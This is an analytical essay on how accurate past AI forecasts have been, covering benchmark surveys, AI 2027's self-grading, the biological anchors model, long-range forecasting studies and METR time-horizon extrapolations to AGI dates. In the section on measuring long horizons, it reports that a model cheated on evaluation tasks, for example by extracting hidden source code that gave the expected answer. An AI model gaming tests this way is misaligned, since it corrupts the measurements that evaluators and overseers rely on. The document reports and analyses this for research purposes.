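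Faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified may explain some of the overestimate. Epoch AI doubted that they had held scores down, because separate analyses put the error rate at 5–10%. In February 2026, however, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59% of them. Those problems make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500, enough to make a forecast score of 88% hard to reach legitimately.

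The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. AI Digest had given respondents a starting figure that used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024, and by December the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion. If respondents had applied their expected growth to the December figure, they would have predicted about $22 billion. The old figure therefore explains a good part of the error, but revenue also grew about 4.8-fold in a year, which hardly anyone expected.

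AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy. Nobody could score the forecast for a fourth category, persuasion, because OpenAI, which chooses the categories it rates, dropped it.

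The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has fewer results so far. In a survey in November and December 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

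A reader pointed out under the article that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The panel's 14% corresponds to about two. A model that could solve 14% of such problems would get five or more out of 15 right about 5% of the time by luck, and a lucky score is more likely here because the question counts the best result from many models. The experts probably underestimated the pace of progress, since AI reached their 2030 figure within weeks, but 15 problems are too few to show by how much.

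A median also does not show that some panelists did better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030.

Professional AI evaluators have also underestimated progress. METR tracks a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes forecasts a METR staff member made in early 2026, when the best model could complete software tasks of about five hours half the time. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later,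 the forecasts already looked "much too conservative". METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, was about 12 hours.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's spring 2026 round, which covered METR's time horizon. By May, the best horizon at an 80% success rate had reached 3 hours 6 minutes. A record can't fall, so any lower forecast for the end of 2026 was already wrong with more than seven months left in the year.

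Metaculus has the longest record of public AI forecasts. In 2023, its staff reviewed the resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and found a Brier score of roughly 0.2. That is better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, but worse than the site's score on other subjects. The AI questions may simply have been harder, so the lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that Metaculus forecasters understand AI less well. Comparing forecasters fairly requires giving them the same questions at the same time.

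### How the authors of AI 2027 graded it

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI progress month by month and includes many numbers. In a 2026 AXRP podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the scenario's overall timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group started writing. He acknowledged that adding detail makes a story less likely. The group therefore graded the scenario by how fast the world was moving along the path it described, rather than simply counting the details that came true.

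AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that quantitative progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the leading company in the scenario was worth $500 billion by June 2025, a little over two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months. Dividing the predicted time by the actual time gives a pace of about 40%, and the group's own figure for valuation was 44%.

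The overall score depends on how the 15 quantitative predictions are averaged. Seven are about computing power, which grew mostly as the scenario predicted. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group instead averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave computing power less weight and produced a score of 58–66%. Lifland and Kokotajlo defend this weighting by arguing that what a given amount of computing power can achieve is more uncertain than how much there will be. Their argument is sensible, and the weighting lowered their own scenario's score.

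In July 2026 the group raised its estimate of the pace to about 75%. This new estimate matches the simple average from the earlier grading only by coincidence.

The 65% leaves out the scenario's descriptive passages, which the group graded separately, mostly with verdicts such as "seems correct". It found most of them to be on pace. The 65% also leaves out newer benchmarks that the group now considers among the most important, because they didn't exist when it wrote the scenario. Some of the descriptive passages were easy to get right. The group admits that its account of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true in April 2025. Others were wrong, including the prediction that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The group now thinks the lead is at most two months.

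One forecast has two possible scores because its published graph contained an error. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) extended METR's time-horizon trend to predict when AI would do all of a company's coding. METR's 80% horizon has moved at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve and 1.04 times the pace of the corrected one. The 0.66 score is fairer for the forecast as published, since readers had seen only that curve in April 2025, but 1.04 is a better test of the underlying model.

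This item will be a harder test in 2026. The corrected curve reaches a horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. To reach that from 3 hours 6 minutes in May, the horizon would have to double more than five times, or about once every six weeks. The doubling time is about four months according to recent estimates, which would give a horizon of roughly 11 hours by the end of December. A score near 1 in February was weak evidence for this part of the forecast, because the predicted curve had not yet turned sharply upwards.

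The lowest score was for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast and had reached only 17% of what the group predicted. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that most of the shortfall came from a bad starting estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group thought uplift was 1.3 in April 2025 and expected it to be 1.6 a year later. If it actually rose from 1.05 to 1.35, it grew by the expected 0.3, but measured from 1.3 it grew by only 0.05, or 17% of the predicted increase.

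Lifland gave a different explanation in the same discussion, saying that the pace was 17% slower than predicted, which would be a score of 83%. Both agree that the starting estimate was too high, but it is still unclear what the 17% measures. AI Futures Project told its readers that the scenario came out before a METR trial in which software developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools.

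The worst item in the February grading may now be close to schedule, if the group has read METR's November report correctly. The group takes from that report that AI speeds up software research by a factor of 1.7, and the scenario has a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. This is a reason to distrust any single figure for the pace, because one disputed measurement can change it so much.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, choosing the items, outcomes and weights themselves. They published their calculations, answered critics and chose the less flattering average, so there is little sign that they cheated, but someone else should do the next grading. Sarma and colleagues recommend independent checks of influential models against outcomes, as climate scientists and economists do with their models.

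### The biological anchors model

*Biological Anchors*, written by Ajeya Cotra for Open Philanthropy in 2020, became the best-known AGI forecast of its time. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, using guesses based on biology, such as the amount of computation in a human brain. She then estimated how quickly companies' effective compute would grow. Effective compute is the computation available for training, adjusted for more efficient algorithms. Her median date for AGI was in the early 2050s.

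If AGI needs 10^*G* times as much effective compute as companies have today, and the amount available multiplies by *g* every year, the wait is

years = *G* / log₁₀ *g*

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a check of the model's assumed growth rate. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of the model in 2023, assumed that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. John Crox compared this with Epoch AI's data and found 10.7-fold growth. If effective compute had to increase by 12 orders of magnitude, this would take about 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year, but under 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's full model is more complicated, but a wrong growth rate affects its forecast in a similar way.

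Most of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, whereas the later estimate was 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate because she thought progress towards AGI would be harder. Both the study's lower rate and her reduction of it made the forecast date later. Cotra had said that this was the part of the model she had researched least.

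With the corrected growth rates, Davidson's version of the model gives AGI in 2030. Alexander concludes that the approach was sound and that one badly estimated number spoiled the result. The new data show whether the model's inputs were accurate, but not whether AGI will arrive in 2030. That forecast looks good in 2026 because many other forecasters now give similar dates, but they could all be wrong.

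*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the method itself failed. One of Cotra's anchors was all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, most of which turns out to come from nematode worms. The essay treats this as a sign that the anchors had little to do with how anyone would build AGI. Alexander's defence is that keeping only the most plausible anchor hardly changes the answer. This defends the 2050s date against that objection, but it also suggests that averaging the anchors added less than it seemed to.

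The essay also attributes much of the recent speed-up to test-time compute (letting a model do more computation while it answers a question), which Cotra's model did not include. Test-time compute may explain some of the rapid progress on benchmarks, but the growth rate alone is enough to explain why her date was late, since it moves the date by a decade or more.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten questioned whether Cotra would have published an early date even with better data. He suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance, and that with a faster growth rate she might have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. As evidence, he noted that she moved her median to 2040 in 2022 mostly because of further thought and conversation rather than new events. Alexander replied that she had little freedom over the algorithms estimate, since only one suitable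 study existed. His reply is convincing about that number, but it doesn't cover her other choices in the model, and neither of them can show what she would have done.

The model was also overconfident, giving less than a 10% probability to dates as early as today's typical forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, had criticised Cotra for using single values for uncertain quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Using a range for each would have raised the probability of early dates, even with the same central estimates.

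### Too slow on benchmarks, too fast on the economy?

These records seem to suggest that surveyed experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks, while people who made bold forecasts expected economic effects too soon, though both conclusions need qualification.

The evidence that experts underestimate AI progress is strongest for forecasts made before ChatGPT and for tests of language and mathematics. The LiveCodeBench Pro result suggests that they still do. But forecasters were too optimistic about robots folding laundry and about classifying altered images, and AI Digest's respondents overestimated progress on some questions and underestimated it on others. Forecasters who expected fast progress were further off on SWE-bench Verified than on most economic questions. *AI 2027* predicted that the top score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

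Among the economic effects of AI, revenue has grown faster than even the bold forecasts, while valuations have grown more slowly. *AI 2027* projected that the leading company would have $18 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had about $20 billion. The scenario's figure for the end of 2026 is $55 billion, but Reuters reported in August, citing a source, that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July. *AI 2027* also projected that the leading company would be worth $2.5 trillion by the end of 2026. Bloomberg reported in late September that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

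Bold forecasters have been less accurate about how much AI changes people's work. The AI Futures Project overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, and Amodei's forecast of when AI would write nearly all code was too early. A company can sell a great deal of AI before its customers become much more productive. Second Thoughts similarly argues that AI companies' revenue is enormous for such a young technology but small compared with what benchmark scores would suggest.

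Forecasts of public reaction have also been too dramatic. The number of Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem was less than a third of what AI Digest's respondents had expected. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't appear. However, it underestimated how soon AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy, predicting 2025 when it happened in late 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Alexander was judging a colleague there, since he helped write *AI 2027*, but the dates are easy to check.

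The comparison between cautious and bold forecasters is weak because the two groups mostly answered different questions. The tournament's resolved AI questions were about test scores and the olympiad, so they can't be used to judge whether its superforecasters would also have underestimated revenue. Finding out which group understands the economy better would require asking both the same questions about revenue, wages and productivity.

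## Does accuracy on near-term questions carry over to AGI dates?

Forecasters sometimes cite their success on other questions as a reason to trust their AGI forecasts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who gave transformative AGI a 0.4% chance by 2043, each listed their "evidence of calibration". Sanders had come 15th in a technology forecasting contest that about 10,000 people signed up for, though most didn't stay active, and first of about 1,000 in forecasting US economic output. Allyn-Feuer had written in January 2020 that the new coronavirus had a significant chance of becoming a pandemic and killing tens of millions of people. Both acknowledged that luck had helped. These are good results, but they concern events at most a few years away, and few involve AI.

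The argument looks stronger when the forecaster's record is about AI itself. It goes roughly like this:

1. A forecaster scored well on questions about where AI benchmarks would stand in a year.
2. She scored well because she understands how AI progresses.
3. Understanding how benchmark scores rise also means understanding what AGI requires.
4. Her understanding will hold for the ten or twenty years until her AGI date.
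5. Her date therefore deserves more trust than other people's.

Her scores establish only the first step of the argument, and the later steps depend on assumptions about why she succeeded, what she was forecasting and how far ahead she was looking.

A forecaster may have done well on near-term questions without understanding AI progress. When AI improves faster than most people expect, the forecasters who give the highest numbers do best on nearly every question, even if they would have given high numbers whatever the evidence. If progress slowed, the same habit would put them near the bottom.

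Some of the traits and methods that make forecasters accurate on near-term questions should carry over to AGI dates better than others. The Good Judgment Project was the forecasting tournament that made superforecasters well known. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the tournament's best forecasters were more intelligent and open-minded than the rest, knew more about politics, and benefited from training in probability and from working in teams. Open-mindedness and probability training ought to help with any subject, but knowledge of politics is unlikely to help much with AGI. The best forecasters also spent more time updating their forecasts, which helps on a question that stays open for months because later forecasts can use news from shortly before the deadline. A government deciding today what to do about AGI in 2035 can't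 use those later forecasts.

Benchmark questions also leave out much of what determines an AGI date. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI can now complete 16-hour software tasks and that this time horizon doubles every four months. One thinks AGI will have arrived when the horizon reaches a working month (160 hours), and the other when it reaches ten working years (20,000 hours). They will make identical time-horizon forecasts for next year and get identical scores, but one expects AGI in a little over a year and the other in about three and a half years. A third forecaster who accepts the same trend but thinks AGI must also be able to repair a boiler could say 2050, and no track record on time horizons could show which of the three is right.

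### Forecasts over 25 years

Evidence on whether anyone can forecast decades ahead is thin. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for studies that had checked forecasts of ten years or more and then commissioned one himself, but he learned little from any of them.

Many of the old forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. Deciding whether a benchmark score amounts to AGI is much the same problem. Other forecasts were precise, but nobody had collected the figures needed to check them. For example, Muehlhauser had trouble finding out whether 400 cities had passed a million people by 2000, as someone had predicted in 1980.

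Even a forecast that clearly came true could be hard to learn from. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so a person who was right half the time might have been well calibrated or badly overconfident. The studies also rarely compared forecasts with a simple rule, such as extending the trend, so Muehlhauser couldn't tell whether the questions had been easy. Questions in the best-run tournaments covered only short periods, and most of those in the Good Judgment Project covered one to six months.

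*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) has since filled part of this gap. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to estimate the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and back the claim with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change or regions secede in 40 cases. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

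The table gives average Brier scores. The base-rate rule was a demanding standard because it assigned every case the frequency actually observed in that period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| New nuclear powers: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| New nuclear powers: base-rate rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
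| Borders and secession: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders and secession: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders and secession: base-rate rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Specialists were more accurate than other well-educated forecasters on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Errors on both subjects grew as the forecast period lengthened, about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons. Part of that growth occurred because more countries change in 25 years than in five, which makes the outcomes harder to predict. Comparing the scores with the base-rate rule allows for this. The nuclear specialists' error was a third of the rule's at ten years and half of it at 25. On borders, everyone's error was about two-thirds of the rule's at ten years and nearly nine-tenths at 25, so forecasters had lost most of their advantage over the rule.

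The nuclear result is impressive because the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. One of them wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. But those three were the only countries on the list that became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' success in spotting them rests on very few events.

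Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear specialists had better science to work with. The engineering needed to build a bomb is well understood, but there are no comparably firm principles for predicting when a region will secede. If AGI mostly requires more chips, power and money, forecasting it may be more like forecasting a weapons programme, which specialists can watch. If it requires an idea that nobody has had yet, forecasting it is probably more like predicting secession. Forecasters disagree about which of these AGI requires, so we can't tell from the study which of them to trust.

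The study's design also favoured forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, where 5% to 25% of cases would change over 25 years. Forecasters have no such frequency for AGI because it has never happened.

Nuclear war is a closer comparison to AGI, since nobody has used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that one would be used within ten years and an 11% chance within 25, while the other forecasters gave 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists got better scores. But the two groups' forecasts were almost the same for the next 50 years (29% and 30%) and the next 100 (40% and 42%), so knowing which group had been more accurate gave no reason to adjust the longer forecasts.

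A nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 would also have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists a Brier score of 0.85 and the others 0.73. The arrival of AGI could spoil a good record in the same way. Someone who gives it a 2% chance every year will score an almost perfect 0.0004 each year until it arrives, and 0.96 in the year it does.

### Near-term accuracy and long-run risk

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 tournament partly to find out whether accurate short-term forecasters see the distant future differently from less accurate ones. It scored the 169 experts and superforecasters on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, then compared their accuracy with their forecasts of long-run risks, such as the risk from AI by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

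Accurate and inaccurate participants held much the same range of views on long-run risk, so a reader who listened only to the accurate ones would come away with roughly the same picture. Nobody will know for decades whether the accurate forecasters are right about that risk.

The test could easily have missed a weak relationship. Even if the calculation included all 169 people, a correlation below about 0.15 would not have counted as significant. Thirty-eight questions also give only a rough measure of a person's accuracy, which pulls the measured correlation towards zero. The institute also compared accuracy with forecasts of catastrophe rather than of AGI dates, and two people who both expect AGI in 2035 can disagree about whether it will be dangerous.

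### How many questions a record needs

Suppose a forecaster gives many events an 80% chance, but only 65% of such events actually happen. That is serious overconfidence. The number of independent questions needed to detect it is approximately

*n* = [(*z*₁√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

where *p*₀ is the stated 80% and *p*₁ the true 65%. Setting *z*₁ to 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly accusing a well-calibrated forecaster to 5%, and setting *z*₂ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching an overconfident one. The result is about 50. A well-calibrated forecaster would expect 40 of the 50 events to happen and an overconfident one 32 or 33, so the test draws the line at about 35.

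Fifty questions sounds manageable, and a large tournament can ask that many in a year. But questions about AI are rarely independent, because so many of the answers depend on how fast language models improve. When every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, *n* questions carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, which is only an illustration, 50 questions are worth about 3. A well-calibrated forecaster would see three independent 80% forecasts all come true 51% of the time, and the overconfident one would manage it 27% of the time, so a perfect result would barely distinguish them.

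Asking more questions in the same year hardly helps. At that correlation, even a million questions would provide only as much information as 3.3 independent ones. Asking questions over more years would help if the surprises in one year were independent of those in the next. At about three independent results a year, the forecaster would have 50 after roughly 16 years, but by then many of the dates now predicted for AGI will have passed.

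Tournament organisers could instead ask about largely unrelated subjects, such as chip exports, robot sales, court rulings and benchmark scores. This would test calibration much sooner. However, many of those questions would have less to do with AGI, so using a forecaster's score to judge their AGI forecasts would depend more on the assumption that skill carries over from one subject to another.

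### What a record can expose

Severe overconfidence takes far fewer questions to detect than moderate overconfidence. If a forecaster's 80% predictions come true only 30% of the time, about five independent questions are enough to show that she is overconfident. If she is that overconfident about next year, readers have good reason to doubt her certainty about 2040.

A forecaster's record on near-term questions can also show that the model behind an AGI date is wrong. Anyone who calculates the date from an assumed rate of progress has to change it if the rate turns out to be wrong, as happened with Cotra's estimate of how quickly algorithms would improve. Checking the rate takes only a few years of data and doesn't require judging the forecaster's general talent. Finding that the rate was right is less informative than finding that it was wrong, because the model may still be wrong about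 how much progress AGI needs.

Some mistakes can be found before the forecast period ends. If the yearly chance of an event stays the same, a 10% chance over five years implies a 41% chance over 25. Most of Tetlock and colleagues' forecasters raised their probabilities too little as the period grew longer. The nuclear specialists came closest to the correct increase and were also the more accurate group on nuclear questions. Readers can check AGI forecasts the same way. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2031 and only 15% by 2051 must believe the yearly chance will fall sharply, and ought to be able to explain why.

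Sarma and colleagues object that no AGI forecast has ever resolved, so nobody has a track record on the question itself. They add that good calibration on short-term, precise questions does not guarantee it on long-term, vague ones. Both points are correct, but a near-term record can still give reasons to reject a forecast. If two forecasters base their dates on the same kind of trend and only one has measured it correctly, it makes sense to prefer that forecaster. If both have measured it correctly, their records don't help us choose between a date of 2030 and a date of 2050.

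Sarma and colleagues also support their case with Armstrong and Sotala's finding that expert predictions of AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. That finding was based on the spreadsheet error that Grace discovered, but Sarma and colleagues' main argument doesn't depend on it. Language models drafted most of their report, and the human fact-checkers missed the mistake.

### AI researchers or superforecasters?

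AI researchers know the subject, but few have shown that they can forecast well. Superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts, but mostly on short-term questions about other subjects. Sarma and colleagues conclude that there is no empirical basis for giving either group more weight on AGI. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on AI systems that make forecasts, summarises earlier research as finding that experts often forecast poorly in their own field and that superforecasters' skill doesn't necessarily carry over to other subjects.

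The 2022 tournament provides some evidence, so "no empirical basis" is a little too strong. Across all its resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Members of the educated public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Both kinds of expertise therefore seem to improve accuracy, by similar amounts overall.

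The experts did better on AI. On average, they gave a probability of 24.6% to the outcomes on the three benchmarks and the mathematics olympiad, compared with 9.7% from the superforecasters. Multiplying each group's four probabilities together favours the experts by about 65 to 1, which would be strong evidence if the four results were independent. If all four reflect a single surprise about language models, they should count as one result, and the typical result favours the experts by only about 2.8 to 1. This is reason to lean towards the experts on questions about language models, but it is weaker evidence about AGI dates, since the experts may have done better because they were already more impressed by AI.

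It is also unclear which experts to ask. Someone who trains language models may know little about chip factories, robots or how quickly hospitals adopt new software, and most definitions of AGI involve at least one of these. The nuclear specialists in Tetlock's study had the advantage of a narrower question.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best reasons, barely changed either group's views.

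Without good evidence for giving some forecasters more weight than others, a simple average of their forecasts is a reasonable choice. In Tetlock and colleagues' data, averages beat most individual forecasters at every time horizon, and averaging helped most at 25 years. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions but can't correct an error everyone shares. Both groups in the tournament underestimated language models, so any average of their forecasts did too.

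The tournament will provide a more direct comparison in 2030. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. The Forecasting Research Institute also hopes to learn from the 2030 results whether forecasters who were accurate over two or three years are still accurate over eight.

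## Which observations, bets or prices could settle the dispute sooner?

A nearer event can help settle a dispute about AGI dates if the two sides give it clearly different probabilities. Suppose forecasters who expect AGI by 2030 give some event in 2027 an 80% chance, while those who expect AGI after 2045 give it 20%. If it happens, the odds of the early view rise by a factor of four, and a reader who thought the two views equally likely should now put 80% on the early one. If it doesn't, the odds shift by the same factor towards the later view. In the earlier comparison between a two-year and a 24-year median, it took more than four years without AGI to move the odds that far.

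An event that both sides expect is a poor test of which side is right. If one side gives it a 95% chance and the other gives it 90%, its happening shifts the odds in favor of the first side by a factor of only about 1.06.

Forecasters rarely say in public what result would change their minds. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt came close in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He recalled reasonably good arguments for expecting very fast progress that year, which might have meant that by August AI could complete eight-hour software tasks half the time. GPT-5, released that month, managed tasks of a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much. He gave no probabilities for the eight-hour result, so readers can't work out how much the shortfall should have changed his view.

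### Extending METR's trend to a date

Greenblatt was using METR's time horizon, which has become the most common starting point for arguments about AGI dates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task about six times. METR fits a curve to the results, on which the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

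The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. The model's 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's update of 20 November 2026 shows a faster recent trend. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

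To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster also has to choose the task length at which AI would count as AGI, or as whatever milestone she has in mind. If the horizon is now *H*₀, the required length is *H* and the doubling time is *d* months, the wait is

months = *d* × log₂(*H* / *H*₀)

If the horizon reaches a 40-hour working week in November 2026, it would need to double 5.6 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. That would take about 23 months if the horizon doubles every four months and about 39 months if it doubles every seven.

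| Required task length | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (160 hours) | July 2027 | January 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | March 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | November 2029 | February 2032 |

The same measurement therefore supports dates almost five years apart, and nobody has shown which task length corresponds to AGI.

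The doubling time could also change. *metr time horizons now 10x year* argues that the recent pace will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, takes up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. A company can multiply a small budget quickly, but not one that already accounts for much of its spending. METR's November figures don't yet show the slowdown, but the predicted period isn't over.

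Errors in the current horizon have a fairly small effect on the forecast date. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. A systematic error as large as the variation between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which shifts the date by about five months at a four-month doubling time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, their times on those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

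### Why long horizons are hard to measure

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually completes. By early 2026, it was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) pointed out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. He concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

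The evidence for how long people take on long tasks was also weak. When METR (2026) expanded its collection in January, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them. The other times were estimates.

METR (2026) then ran into a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon depended on what METR did with those attempts:

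| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure seems the most sensible choice, but it probably makes the horizon too short, since a model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes most of the information about long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. With a four-month doubling time, the difference between the lowest and highest figures, which comes entirely from how one model is scored, moves a projected AGI date by more than 18 months.

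Forecasters would need several well-measured models, or a second year of measurements, to tell a four-month doubling time from a seven-month one. Starting from 40 hours, a horizon that doubles every four months would reach 320 hours after a year, and one that doubles every seven months would reach about 130. Those figures differ by a factor of 2.5, while the ends of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of 13.

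METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks to deal with the shortage. It also added open-ended tasks, which may prove more useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its own researchers judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

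Critics had long complained that the older tasks were too tidy. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and the people METR timed were a small, biased sample. METR concedes much of the point about realism, since its tasks require no cooperation, seldom punish mistakes and can be marked by a computer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of work, such as self-driving and using a computer, and found similar exponential trends, although at very different task lengths and with weaker data.

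Witkin's "almost nothing" goes too far, because an unrealistic measure can still track real improvement. But people who expect AGI in 2028 and people who expect it in 2050 may both predict that AI will keep getting better at tidy tasks. They are much less likely to agree about when METR's researchers will want to use an evaluation designed by an AI, so that result would be stronger evidence about which forecast is right.

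### AI's share of AI research

Many early forecasts depend on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. People who expect the loop to start by 2027 should predict different things about AI companies now than people who expect it decades later or never. Sarma and colleagues call such a speedup the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. They suggest reconsidering later dates if AI completes software projects of several weeks by itself or substantially automates more than half of AI research. If METR's trend holds, AI could meet the first condition on benchmark tasks within about half a year. To apply the second, someone would have to decide whether to measure research by hours, experiments or importance.

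Anthropic measures its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. It has also set itself a threshold, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Read literally, the threshold requires progress to stay twice as fast, so a jump after one good model would not meet it.

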